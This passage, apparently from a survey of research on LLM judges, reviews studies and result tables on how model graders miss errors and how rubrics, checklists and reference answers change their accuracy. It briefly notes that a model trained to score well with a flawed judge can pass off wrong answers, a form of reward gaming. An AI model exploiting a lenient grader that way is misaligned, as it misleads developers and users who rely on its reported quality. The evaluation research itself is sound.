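A wrong answer often comes with reasons, and reading them might lead the judge to the same conclusion. This could be tested by showing a judge the same wrong answer with and without its reasoning, but the available evidence is less direct.

If answers tended to persuade judges, the judges should pass many wrong answers and reject few right ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2 did this in the quiz experiment, although a habit of replying "correct" would produce the same pattern. GPT-4 Turbo made both kinds of mistake at about the same rate, which looks more like inconsistency than persuasion.

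Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this more directly in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. Ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, produced answers with a specified property and then judged whether the answers had it. One of the twelve tests involved wrong answers supported by deliberately flawed reasoning. On that test, the models averaged 0.79 after correction for chance, which for a yes-or-no question means being right about 90% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.89. The flawed reasoning therefore seldom misled the models, although Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.47.

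These results may overstate the judges' accuracy, because a model can deliberately make only the mistakes it can recognize. GPT-4's errors in ReaLMistake were unintentional, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted most of them in two of the three tasks. The models and tasks differ, but this suggests that shared mistakes are a bigger problem than persuasive arguments. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate consistent judgment from a tendency to answer yes.

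Another reason to distrust a model's approval of its own work is that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In a comparison of ten models, those that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in medical answers. The finding is modest, because the pattern did not hold when comparing medical topics within a single model.

### Don't people miss errors too?

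Hurried people can miss more errors than GPT-4 does. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with crowd workers on 100 answers to everyday questions about subjects such as science and history. The two agreed on whether an answer contained any factual error only 61% of the time. GPT-4 had found errors in about half the answers, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.22.

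The researchers then carefully checked 30 of the 39 disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them (standard error 7.8 points). If that share held for all 39, GPT-4 would have been right in about 30 and the crowd workers in about nine. Even if both were right whenever they agreed, the crowd workers would have judged only about 70 of the 100 answers correctly, compared with about 91 for GPT-4.

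Those are upper limits, because the researchers didn't check the 61 answers on which GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed, and both may have missed the same errors there. The sample was also small, and the researchers were checking a tool they had used elsewhere in the paper.

Wu and Aji's crowd workers hardly distinguished between correct answers and those with one minor error, and they rated long answers with major errors above short, correct ones. Son and colleagues asked three people to check the specific passages that contained planted errors in 88 answers, and discarded 34 of the answers because at least one reviewer missed the error.

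This is a good argument against replacing GPT-4 with hurried crowd workers. It also means that a judge may disagree with human labels because the labels are wrong. But in ReaLMistake, experts who took their time caught between 82% and 95% of GPT-4's errors, while GPT-4 Turbo caught between 12% and 60%. The missed errors can still harm a reader who relies on the answer, or a developer who trains a model to score well with the judge.

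### Which errors do judges catch?

Judges are best at catching errors that they can work out from the question itself. The improvement on JudgeBench between GPT-4o and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, shows this clearly:

| Type of question | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning | 54.1% | 89.8% |
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Coding | 59.5% | 100% |

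The coding score is based on only 42 pairs, but the general pattern makes sense. More reasoning lets a judge redo a calculation or trace a program step by step. It helps less when the judge lacks a fact it needs, and o3-mini's lowest score was on knowledge questions.

The older results show the same distinction. In the experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo missed far fewer calculation errors than false facts. In ReaLMistake it did best on the mathematics problems, where most of GPT-4's faulty answers broke a requirement stated in the task. It did far worse on claim checking, even though it was given the evidence. A judge that has the facts can still miss an error if it doesn't compare them with every detail of the answer. The Korean test showed that a judge is especially likely to miss one wrong word in an otherwise good answer.

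Faulty reasoning is also harder to catch when it leads to the right answer. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests, the average score fell from 0.79 for wrong answers with flawed reasoning to 0.58 for right answers with flawed reasoning. For right answers with incomplete reasoning, it was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. *RealMath-Eval* found the same leniency in its examples of marked mathematics, where the judge gave too much credit to solutions that took a plausible path or reached the correct result without the steps the marking scheme required.

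## Does telling the judge what to check make it better?

Telling a judge what to check usually helps if the instruction points to the fault the answer actually has. In a November 2026 test, a judge could barely tell useful explanations from useless ones when asked whether their reasons were correct, but it separated them almost perfectly when asked whether acting on them would work.

More detailed instructions don't reliably help. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings were no closer to human ratings when it was given a full scoring guide than when it was given only the criterion's name, and it missed more errors with rubrics in the experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues. Instructions also can't cover faults that their writer didn't foresee. The judge can find such faults by solving the task itself, but only if it is able to solve it.

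### One flawed answer, seven kinds of instruction

In the invented drug trial described earlier, pain fell by 12% more on the drug than on a placebo over eight weeks in adults over 60 with knee arthritis. A judge has the trial report and must grade this answer: "The drug reduced arthritis pain by 42% more than a placebo over eight weeks." The answer gives the wrong figure and leaves out who took part.

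| Instruction | Example | Effect on this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plea for care | "Judge carefully and accurately." | Points to neither fault |
| Named criterion | "Rate the answer's accuracy." | Covers the wrong figure, but perhaps not the missing patients |
| Scored rubric | "5 = no errors, 3 = one error, 1 = mostly false." | Sets the penalty, if the judge finds the error |
| Checklist | "Does it give the size of the effect? Does it name the comparison? Does it say how long the trial lasted?" | The answer passes all three questions |
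| Worked example | An answer about another drug that loses marks for a wrong dose | Shows that a wrong number should cost marks |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Answer the question yourself from the report, then grade." | Could reveal both faults |
| Targeted question | "Is the percentage the same as in the report?" | Reveals the wrong figure only |

Researchers often tell the judge what to check and also ask it to be careful. There is little direct evidence on whether asking for care helps. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models for accurate summaries, the request led to more overclaiming, but they tested models that were writing summaries rather than judging them.

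### What helped GPT-4 in 2023?

In the best-known early test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers of two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten mathematics questions. It compared each pair in both orders, which gave 20 judgments for each judging prompt. The researchers counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
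| Default | 14 |
| Solve the problem, then grade | 6 |
| Grade with GPT-4's own earlier solution in view | 3 |

None of the prompts told GPT-4 which mistakes to look for. The two better prompts, the second and third, made it solve the problem itself. GPT-4 could already solve some of the problems it misjudged, but the answers it was grading misled it. With the second prompt, it still often repeated mistakes from those answers. For the third prompt, GPT-4 wrote its solution separately, before seeing the answers, so it couldn't copy from them.

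The drop from 14 failures to six is large even for such a small test, but the further drop to three could easily be chance. The count covers only wrong answers that GPT-4 passed, so it doesn't show whether the new prompts also led it to reject more correct answers.

The same researchers tried to reduce position bias with worked examples. When they gave GPT-4 three sample judgments, one for each possible verdict, the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when two very similar answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They note that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Worked examples also brought GPT-4's profoundness ratings down to the human level, though those examples nearly gave it the answer.

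A larger test shows more clearly which faults an instruction helps with. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It is a set of 419 pairs of answers, one that does what the user asked and one that doesn't. For 319 of the pairs, they chose a bad answer that was misleading, often because it was more polished. They then gave GPT-4 a few general rules, such as "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction".

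The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In the last two columns, GPT-4 wrote either its own criteria for the question or its own answer before judging.

| The bad answer | Pairs | No rules | Rules | Rules, reasons first | Rules, own criteria | Rules, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a similar question from the same dataset | 134 | 64.2% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 83.2% | 80.6% |
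| Answers a similar question written by GPT-4 | 92 | 76.6% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 89.7% | 87.5% |
| Answers the right question unhelpfully or incorrectly | 47 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 74.5% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Written by the researchers | 46 | 75.0% | 80.4% | 73.9% | 81.5% | 84.8% |
| Average of the four groups | 319 | 73.1% | 80.8% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 82.6% |

The rules added 10 to 15 points when the bad answer addressed a different question, which is the fault the rules describe, but only one point when it addressed the right question badly. That second group has only 47 pairs, and GPT-4 wrote the bad answers, so it may have been less able to spot their faults. Some of the overall gain probably also came from telling GPT-4 what the researchers meant by "better", since a judge without the rules could reasonably have given some credit for style.

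Asking GPT-4 to give its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy by four points compared with the rules alone. This seems to conflict with the mathematics result, but the mathematics prompt required GPT-4 to solve the problem, while this one required only a brief comment on two finished answers.

### Do targeted questions find more errors than a request for a review?

In a pilot for *ReviewerGPT?*, a small study of scientific reviewing, Liu and Shah (2023) found GPT-4's responses much more useful when they asked it a specific question, such as whether a paper contained an error, than when they told it to write a review. Their main test therefore compared only different ways of asking for errors and didn't include a plain request for a review. For this test, they wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error planted in each.

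They collected three responses per prompt and counted an error as found if any of the three identified it. The last column counts every response separately, using their published results.

| Prompt | Papers with the error found | Responses that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the claims are valid | 5 of 13 | 13 of 39 |
| The same, after one worked example | 6 of 13 | 13 of 39 |
| Check the paper a few sentences at a time | 7 of 13 | 19 of 39 |

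The worked example did not change how often GPT-4 found the error. GPT-4 found it most often when going through the paper in parts, perhaps because it had less to check at once. This method also gave GPT-4 a hint, because Liu and Shah presented each main claim on its own.

GPT-4 missed the errors in the other six papers whichever prompt it was given. None of those papers contained a full proof of its claim, so GPT-4 couldn't find a faulty step. It would have had to know from elsewhere that the claim was false, and telling it to check the claim didn't give it that knowledge.

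Liu and Shah also tested yes-or-no questions. Authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS fill in a checklist about their papers, and GPT-4 checked 119 of their "yes" answers against the relevant parts of the text. It was right 86.6% of the time, but so were the authors, so a judge that always agreed with them would have scored the same. GPT-4 disputed three-quarters of the false answers, so it wasn't just agreeing. About half of its errors were on questions that the text couldn't settle, for example because the information was in a figure.

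GPT-4 did worst when it had to choose the better of two abstracts. It was wrong on six of ten pairs, even though Liu and Shah had made one abstract in each pair clearly better. In one case it preferred the weaker abstract because of its bombastic language. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results fit the pilot's finding that narrow questions work better.

### Can a specific question be the wrong one?

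Arunkumar V (2026) found in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that asking the judge a specific question can hide a serious fault. The study covers explanations of why an application or request failed. In one example, a family applies for public housing but has assets over the limit and a home it could live in, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explains that the assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be rejected again because of the home.

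Twenty models wrote explanations for cases like this, using seven sets of rules for government benefits, student aid and access to computer systems. Because the rules were exact, a program could check whether changing the facts named in an explanation could ever reverse the decision. Three judges rated 2,800 of the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were correct, whether changing exactly those facts would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall.

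Arunkumar V measured how well each rating separated useful explanations from useless ones by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen useful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen useless one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(useful rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

Suppose two useful explanations get scores of 5 and 4, and two useless ones get 4 and 2. The useful explanation scores higher in three of the four possible pairings and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

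| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, correct reasons | AUROC, would it work? | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

A reason can be true but useless, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong to give high marks for correctness. But their correctness ratings barely distinguished explanations that named a real reason from those that didn't (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56).

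However, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma did almost as well on the vague question about overall quality as on the targeted one, and Qwen did much better on the vague question. One reason is that the judges rated quality just after considering whether the advice would work. When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 of the explanations again with one question at a time, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUROC for the targeted question stayed at about 0.97.

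An AUROC of 0.89 is still far higher than the result from the question about correct reasons. So a strong judge could find most of the problem without help, but detected it much less well when asked a narrow question about something else. The same thing may have happened when Doddapaneni and colleagues named hallucination as the criterion and GPT-4 Turbo missed more removed facts.

Qwen's score of 0.67 also shows that asking a judge the right question isn't enough. The judge has to work out what the rules would decide after the change, and Qwen apparently wasn't good enough at this. Like a correlation, AUROC doesn't measure how lenient a judge is.

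### When does a detailed rubric help?

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared prompts with three levels of detail. The shortest asked for a quality score from 1 to 5. The second added only the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The third defined the criterion and described each score, so that a story "full of absurd things" would get 1 and one that made complete sense would get 5. They tested the prompts on eight datasets of texts that people had rated, covering 34 criteria in total.

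The table shows correlations with the human ratings. The first row is for GPT-4 Turbo, and the others are averages over several judges.

| What people rated | No criterion | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| News summaries | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| Stories, in one of two collections | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
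| Completeness | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Insightfulness | 0.327 | 0.444 | 0.339 |

GPT-4 Turbo's scores matched people's ratings slightly better when the prompt named the criterion, but the full rubric didn't help. The small gain is less impressive than it looks, because a judge given no criterion produces a general score, which can't match people's separate ratings for, say, fluency and surprise. Naming the criterion tells the judge which rating to predict.

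Full rubrics helped most with unusual qualities, such as how engaging a story is, and with step-by-step reasoning. They didn't help with completeness, the criterion closest to the complaint about vague answers, but the judges already agreed with people fairly well on that. For insightfulness, naming the criterion helped, but adding the detailed rubric cancelled the benefit, possibly because the models' default standard for insight was closer to the human raters' than the written definition was.

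A rubric also can't replace the ability to do the task. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for logical correctness correlated with people's at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama-3 70B. It was the only judge that gave illogical answers low scores, while the others mostly rated them very good.

Detailed criteria may be redundant if the judge has an official answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to twelve Taiwanese examination questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answers barely changed agreement between the judges, which went from 0.880 to 0.888 on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable. Scores rose by 1.6% of full marks. Removing the official answers as well did far more damage. Agreement between judges doesn't prove their marks are right, but these small changes suggest that the criteria added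 little.

### Are yes-or-no checklists better?

Checklists break a broad judgment into small ones, and they seem to help more with comparing answers than with scoring them. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them on eight judges. The judges compared pairs of answers from LLMBar and other collections, and scored 250 answers that experts had rated from 1 to 5.

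In comparisons, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. Using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, including all six for GPT-4o. In scoring, it made no significant difference in any combination.

A checklist can also lead a judge to penalise an answer for omitting something nobody asked for. One task was to name the programming language of a line of code. One checklist item was whether the response had identified a particular function as typical of C, although a correct answer needed only the language's name. Qwen2.5-7B's judgments matched people's less closely when it used this checklist.

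Furuhashi and colleagues looked more closely at checklists that had made this small judge worse. For about 40% of the questions, removing that question alone improved the judge's agreement with people, though usually by very little. The researchers read the most harmful questions and considered more than 85% of them reasonable. They suggest that the human ratings may have been inconsistent. Another possibility is that the judge answered reasonable questions badly or gave them too much weight.

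The most useful checklists for GPT-4o were written with possible answers in mind. For a calculus problem, an ordinary checklist included a question about whether the response had applied the right rule, while the more specific one included a question about whether it had reached 4x + 5. A question like that is close to a reference answer, so it makes the judge's work easier, but if the checklist's writer makes a mistake, the marking will be wrong too.

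### Does the judge follow the rubric?

Judges don't always base their verdict on the criteria in front of them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Their judges compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict that verdict from the five scores:

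overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

Each β is the weight that best fits a judge's verdicts. The researchers also tried a more flexible formula that included squares and products of the scores. The unexplained share is the part of the variation in the verdicts that the five scores can't predict.

| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
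| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate how far the judges departed from the rubric. The rubric included an instruction to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of request, so a judge that gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry would be following it, even though a formula with fixed weights couldn't predict its verdicts. Feuer and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a verdict. Still, far less was unexplained for GPT-4o mini, which used the same rubric, so these problems probably don't account for all of DeepSeek's 90%.

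The five scores were also highly correlated, above 0.93 for most pairs. Some correlation is natural because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but correlations this high mean that asking for five scores gives little more information than asking for one.

A rubric can also list the right criteria without saying how to weigh them. Suppose one answer about how to reach a campus gives two options and their cost, while another briefly recommends one. A rubric that rewards both thoroughness and brevity doesn't determine which answer is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six open models the exact result on each criterion and told them to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better on at least one criterion. Without reasoning, the models still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. They made no mistakes when one answer was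 at least as good on every criterion.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. On a related test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't make up for a priority missing from the rubric. When the rubric didn't specify how to settle conflicts, in 29.8% of 400 cases GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner without stating its assumption.

The other questions in a prompt can also change a judge's verdict on each one, even when the answer under review stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. The change in GPT-6 Luna's quality ratings is an example, but interference need not reduce accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judging a whole rubric at once with judging each criterion separately on RiceChem, a set of chemistry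 answers. Across three judges, the difference in accuracy ranged from 0.9 points in favour of separate questions to 2.2 points in favour of the whole rubric, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

### Why can't an instruction catch an unforeseen error?

An instruction can't direct a judge to an error that the instruction's writer never considered. Suppose a user asks for a column of totals in a sales spreadsheet, without changes to the other sheets. A rubric might check that the column exists, that its numbers are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both pass, but the second will show wrong totals as soon as someone edits the sales figures. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use this example in *RubricCraft* and call a rubric incomplete if attempts differ in an important way that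 no criterion covers.

One study compared two sets of rubrics for 259 real spreadsheet tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for both. For the first set, the rubric's writer saw only the task and the original spreadsheet. For the second, the writer also saw what had changed in the correct spreadsheet, and a further process could revise the rubric after testing it on an attempted solution. The judge passed 42.6% of 312 wrong spreadsheets with the first set and 29.5% with the second. It also failed 2.6% of the correct spreadsheets with the first set and none with the second, so the improvement didn't come from extra strictness.

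The gain probably comes more from seeing the correct result than from studying attempts. Most of the rubrics needed no revision, and revising them after a single attempt did not change the grading. Attempts by three different models were more informative. Reviewing agents examined 19 of the revisions that were prompted only by using different models, and judged 11 to be improvements and four to be harmful.

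*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which developers discover missing criteria and change their standards as they read a model's outputs. Teachers do the same when they adjust a marking scheme after seeing common mistakes. Criteria drift means that nobody can write a complete rubric before seeing any answers, and that a rubric may need revision whenever the model changes.

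Testing a judge on each existing criterion is a good way to find out whether it can apply that criterion, but it can't reveal that a criterion is missing. For such a test, *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, prepared two examples for each of 109 criteria, one that clearly met the criterion and one that broke it in a way the judge had to search for.

Comparing attempts can also miss errors, because it reveals only the points on which they differ. In one of the harmful revisions that Hasanbeig and colleagues describe, the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

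## Does giving the judge the correct answer work better than instructions?

Giving the judge the correct answer usually works better than instructions when a question has only one correct answer. In the experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues, a reference answer reduced the number of errors GPT-4 Turbo missed more than any rubric or named criterion did. But a reference can make judging worse when many different answers are acceptable. In an October 2026 experiment, references helped a judge mark factual questions but led the same judge to reject correct sentences in news summaries.

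Instructions can direct a judge to look for particular errors, but the judge may need a reference answer or source document to recognise them. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't settle the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. Once it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

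### Can a judge mark a question it can't answer?

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues found in *No Free Labels* (2025) that a judge marks such questions badly unless it has a correct answer to compare with. For the study, financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all 200 questions. They obtained three human verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers and left out the 14% with no clear result.

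Five of the six models then judged the answers. Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table shows how well three of these judges agreed with the human verdicts in single-answer scoring, measured by Cohen's κ.

| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
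| GPT-4o, questions it got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all questions | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it got right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
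| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it got wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o agreed poorly with people on questions it had got wrong, and giving it its own answer as a reference didn't help. A human-written reference raised its agreement (κ) on those questions from 0.16 to 0.81. That is higher than the 0.59 for questions it had got right, possibly because κ corrects for chance agreement. The two sets of questions had about equal scores on F1, which doesn't make that correction.

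The quality of the reference mattered more than the size of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with references it wrote itself. Rewording the prompts did not change the order.

Part of the gain comes from the design of the test, because the human markers saw the same references as the judges and their guidelines told them to grade as if the references were right. References written by a model also help if a person checks them, though less than human-written ones. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had a κ of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct, and 0.69 with human-written answers.

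Checking the reference answers is essential. MT-Bench comes with reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. When the researchers planted errors in the references, the judges' κ fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference. References taken at random from other questions did not lower κ (0.50), probably because they are easy to recognize as irrelevant.

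These results also show a limit to having GPT-4 solve a problem before marking it, as in the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. If its solution is wrong, GPT-4 marks the answer against an incorrect reference.

### Are judges too generous without a reference?

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to pass wrong answers when they had no reference answer. The researchers then added a reference answer to the prompt, in different positions. This reversed as many as 85% of the judge's verdicts in some settings, though the effect was typically smaller. A comparison with human verdicts on some of the answers suggests that the changes were generally improvements.

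Graded scores show the same tendency. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated answers to 5,000 prompts without a reference answer, and their scores clustered near the top of the scale.

However, a judge without a reference can also be too strict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. The correct answers were figures, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, that the researchers could calculate from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems produced 4,530 answers, about 80% of them wrong. Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 11.1% of the wrong answers but rejected 30.7% of the right ones.

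Even Opus passed 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, compared with 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched articles. The database system's wrong answers may have looked more credible because they were the results of real calculations, such as a mean when the correct answer was a median.

The prompt may also affect whether a judge is generous or strict. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a list of error types to look for, and without the original article it flagged 80% of the correct sentences in news summaries. A judge asked to find errors may report too many when it has no source to check them against.

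### The answer or the facts behind it?

A judge can work from the correct answer or from the facts needed to check an answer. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on different tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. One task used 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, with one correct and one made-up answer in each pair. The other used 632 sentences from news summaries. People had marked about half of these sentences as containing errors.

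The scores are balanced accuracy, which here means the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct items not flagged. Chance is 0.5. The judge's input always included the answer or summary, and on the factual task it also included the question.

| Task and added material | Errors flagged | Correct items flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, nothing added | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
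| Factual questions, relevant knowledge | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Factual questions, reference answer | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |
| News summaries, nothing added | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| News summaries, article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| News summaries, reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| News summaries, article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

(The 83% and 95% follow from the other figures in their rows.)

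On factual questions, both the knowledge and the reference helped mainly by stopping the judge from flagging correct answers. The reference has an unfair advantage here, because a correct answer repeats it. The share of errors flagged is a fairer comparison, and it was only three points higher with the reference than with the knowledge. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but two repeats gave almost the same result.

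When the judge received the answer without the question, its balanced accuracy on the factual task rose by 0.145, and it flagged only 20% of the correct answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer, which then acted as a poor reference. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

On news summaries, giving the judge a reference summary worked no better than giving it nothing. When the judge also had the article, adding the reference raised the share of correct sentences flagged as errors from 31% to 70%. This is probably because two good summaries can select different facts. In the drug example, a reference summary might include the 12% reduction in pain but leave out the length of the trial. A judge that relied on this summary could flag "over eight weeks" as an error, even though the trial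 report confirms it.

The news result comes from one dataset and one judge. A complaint also counted if it appeared in any of three attempts, which raises the number of false alarms. But this rule applied to all four conditions, so it doesn't explain why adding the reference made the judge worse when it already had the article.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues separated the effects of instructions and knowledge more directly. The judge checked 166 answers that an assistant had based on retrieved passages. It was given the passages, a statement of what the answer had to do, both, or neither. The passages accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors, a gain of 32 percentage points. The stated requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. The researchers chose this breakdown after their planned analysis failed to give the predicted result, so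 the finding needs to be replicated. Still, it suggests that instructions and knowledge help in different ways, and that a judge may need both.

### When are the facts not enough?

Facts help only if the judge can work out the answer from them. Han and colleagues gave their judges up to eight of the passages each system had retrieved, along with any database queries and results. This helped little compared with the answer key, as the table shows.

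| Judge and added material | κ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, nothing added | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, nothing added | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |

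Opus can't use eight passages to confirm a median drawn from hundreds of devices. The database queries were more useful, because Opus could spot faults in them, such as a filter that included the wrong materials. Giving Opus the queries reduced the share of wrong database answers it marked as correct from 46.6% to 26.0%, but giving it the answer key reduced that share to 0.8%.

The key came with a rule for how close a figure had to be to count as correct, so some of the improvement may be due to that instruction. Even so, Qwen3-14B with the key did better than Opus, a 2026 frontier model, without it. Krumdick and colleagues found the same reversal with GPT-4o and a much smaller judge.

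### Does the judge accept the reference?

Some judges disregard a reference that contradicts their own answer to the question. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference with a false one, either a plausible alternative or an unrelated answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The judge had to decide whether an answer matched the given reference, so it should have passed answers that repeated the false reference and failed those that gave the true answer.

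The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the 13 judges lost on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Unrelated false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when it was given unrelated references. The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss only from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although this helped a little when the false reference was plausible. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

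A judge is sometimes right to overrule a false reference. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, one planted reference mixed up the definitions of two retirement products. GPT-4o detected the mistake and passed the correct answer anyway, which is what a developer with a faulty answer key would want. A judge could also reject a true reference because its own knowledge is out of date. But judges lost the least accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts, perhaps because they had less confidence in their own answers to those questions.

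Lee and colleagues also took questions on which the judge's own answer disagreed with the true reference, and replaced that reference with the judge's answer. The judge's accuracy hardly changed. They take this as evidence that judges follow references that match their own answers. More reassuringly, it also implies that judges followed true references about as well when those references contradicted their own answers. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) likewise reports that models could judge answers accurately with a reference even when they had answered the question incorrectly themselves.

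The strength of the judge's belief may help reconcile these results with the harm from planted errors. For example, a judge may reject an absurd answer to a familiar science question but accept a subtle mistake in a finance calculation.

### What if the reference leaves out a correct answer?

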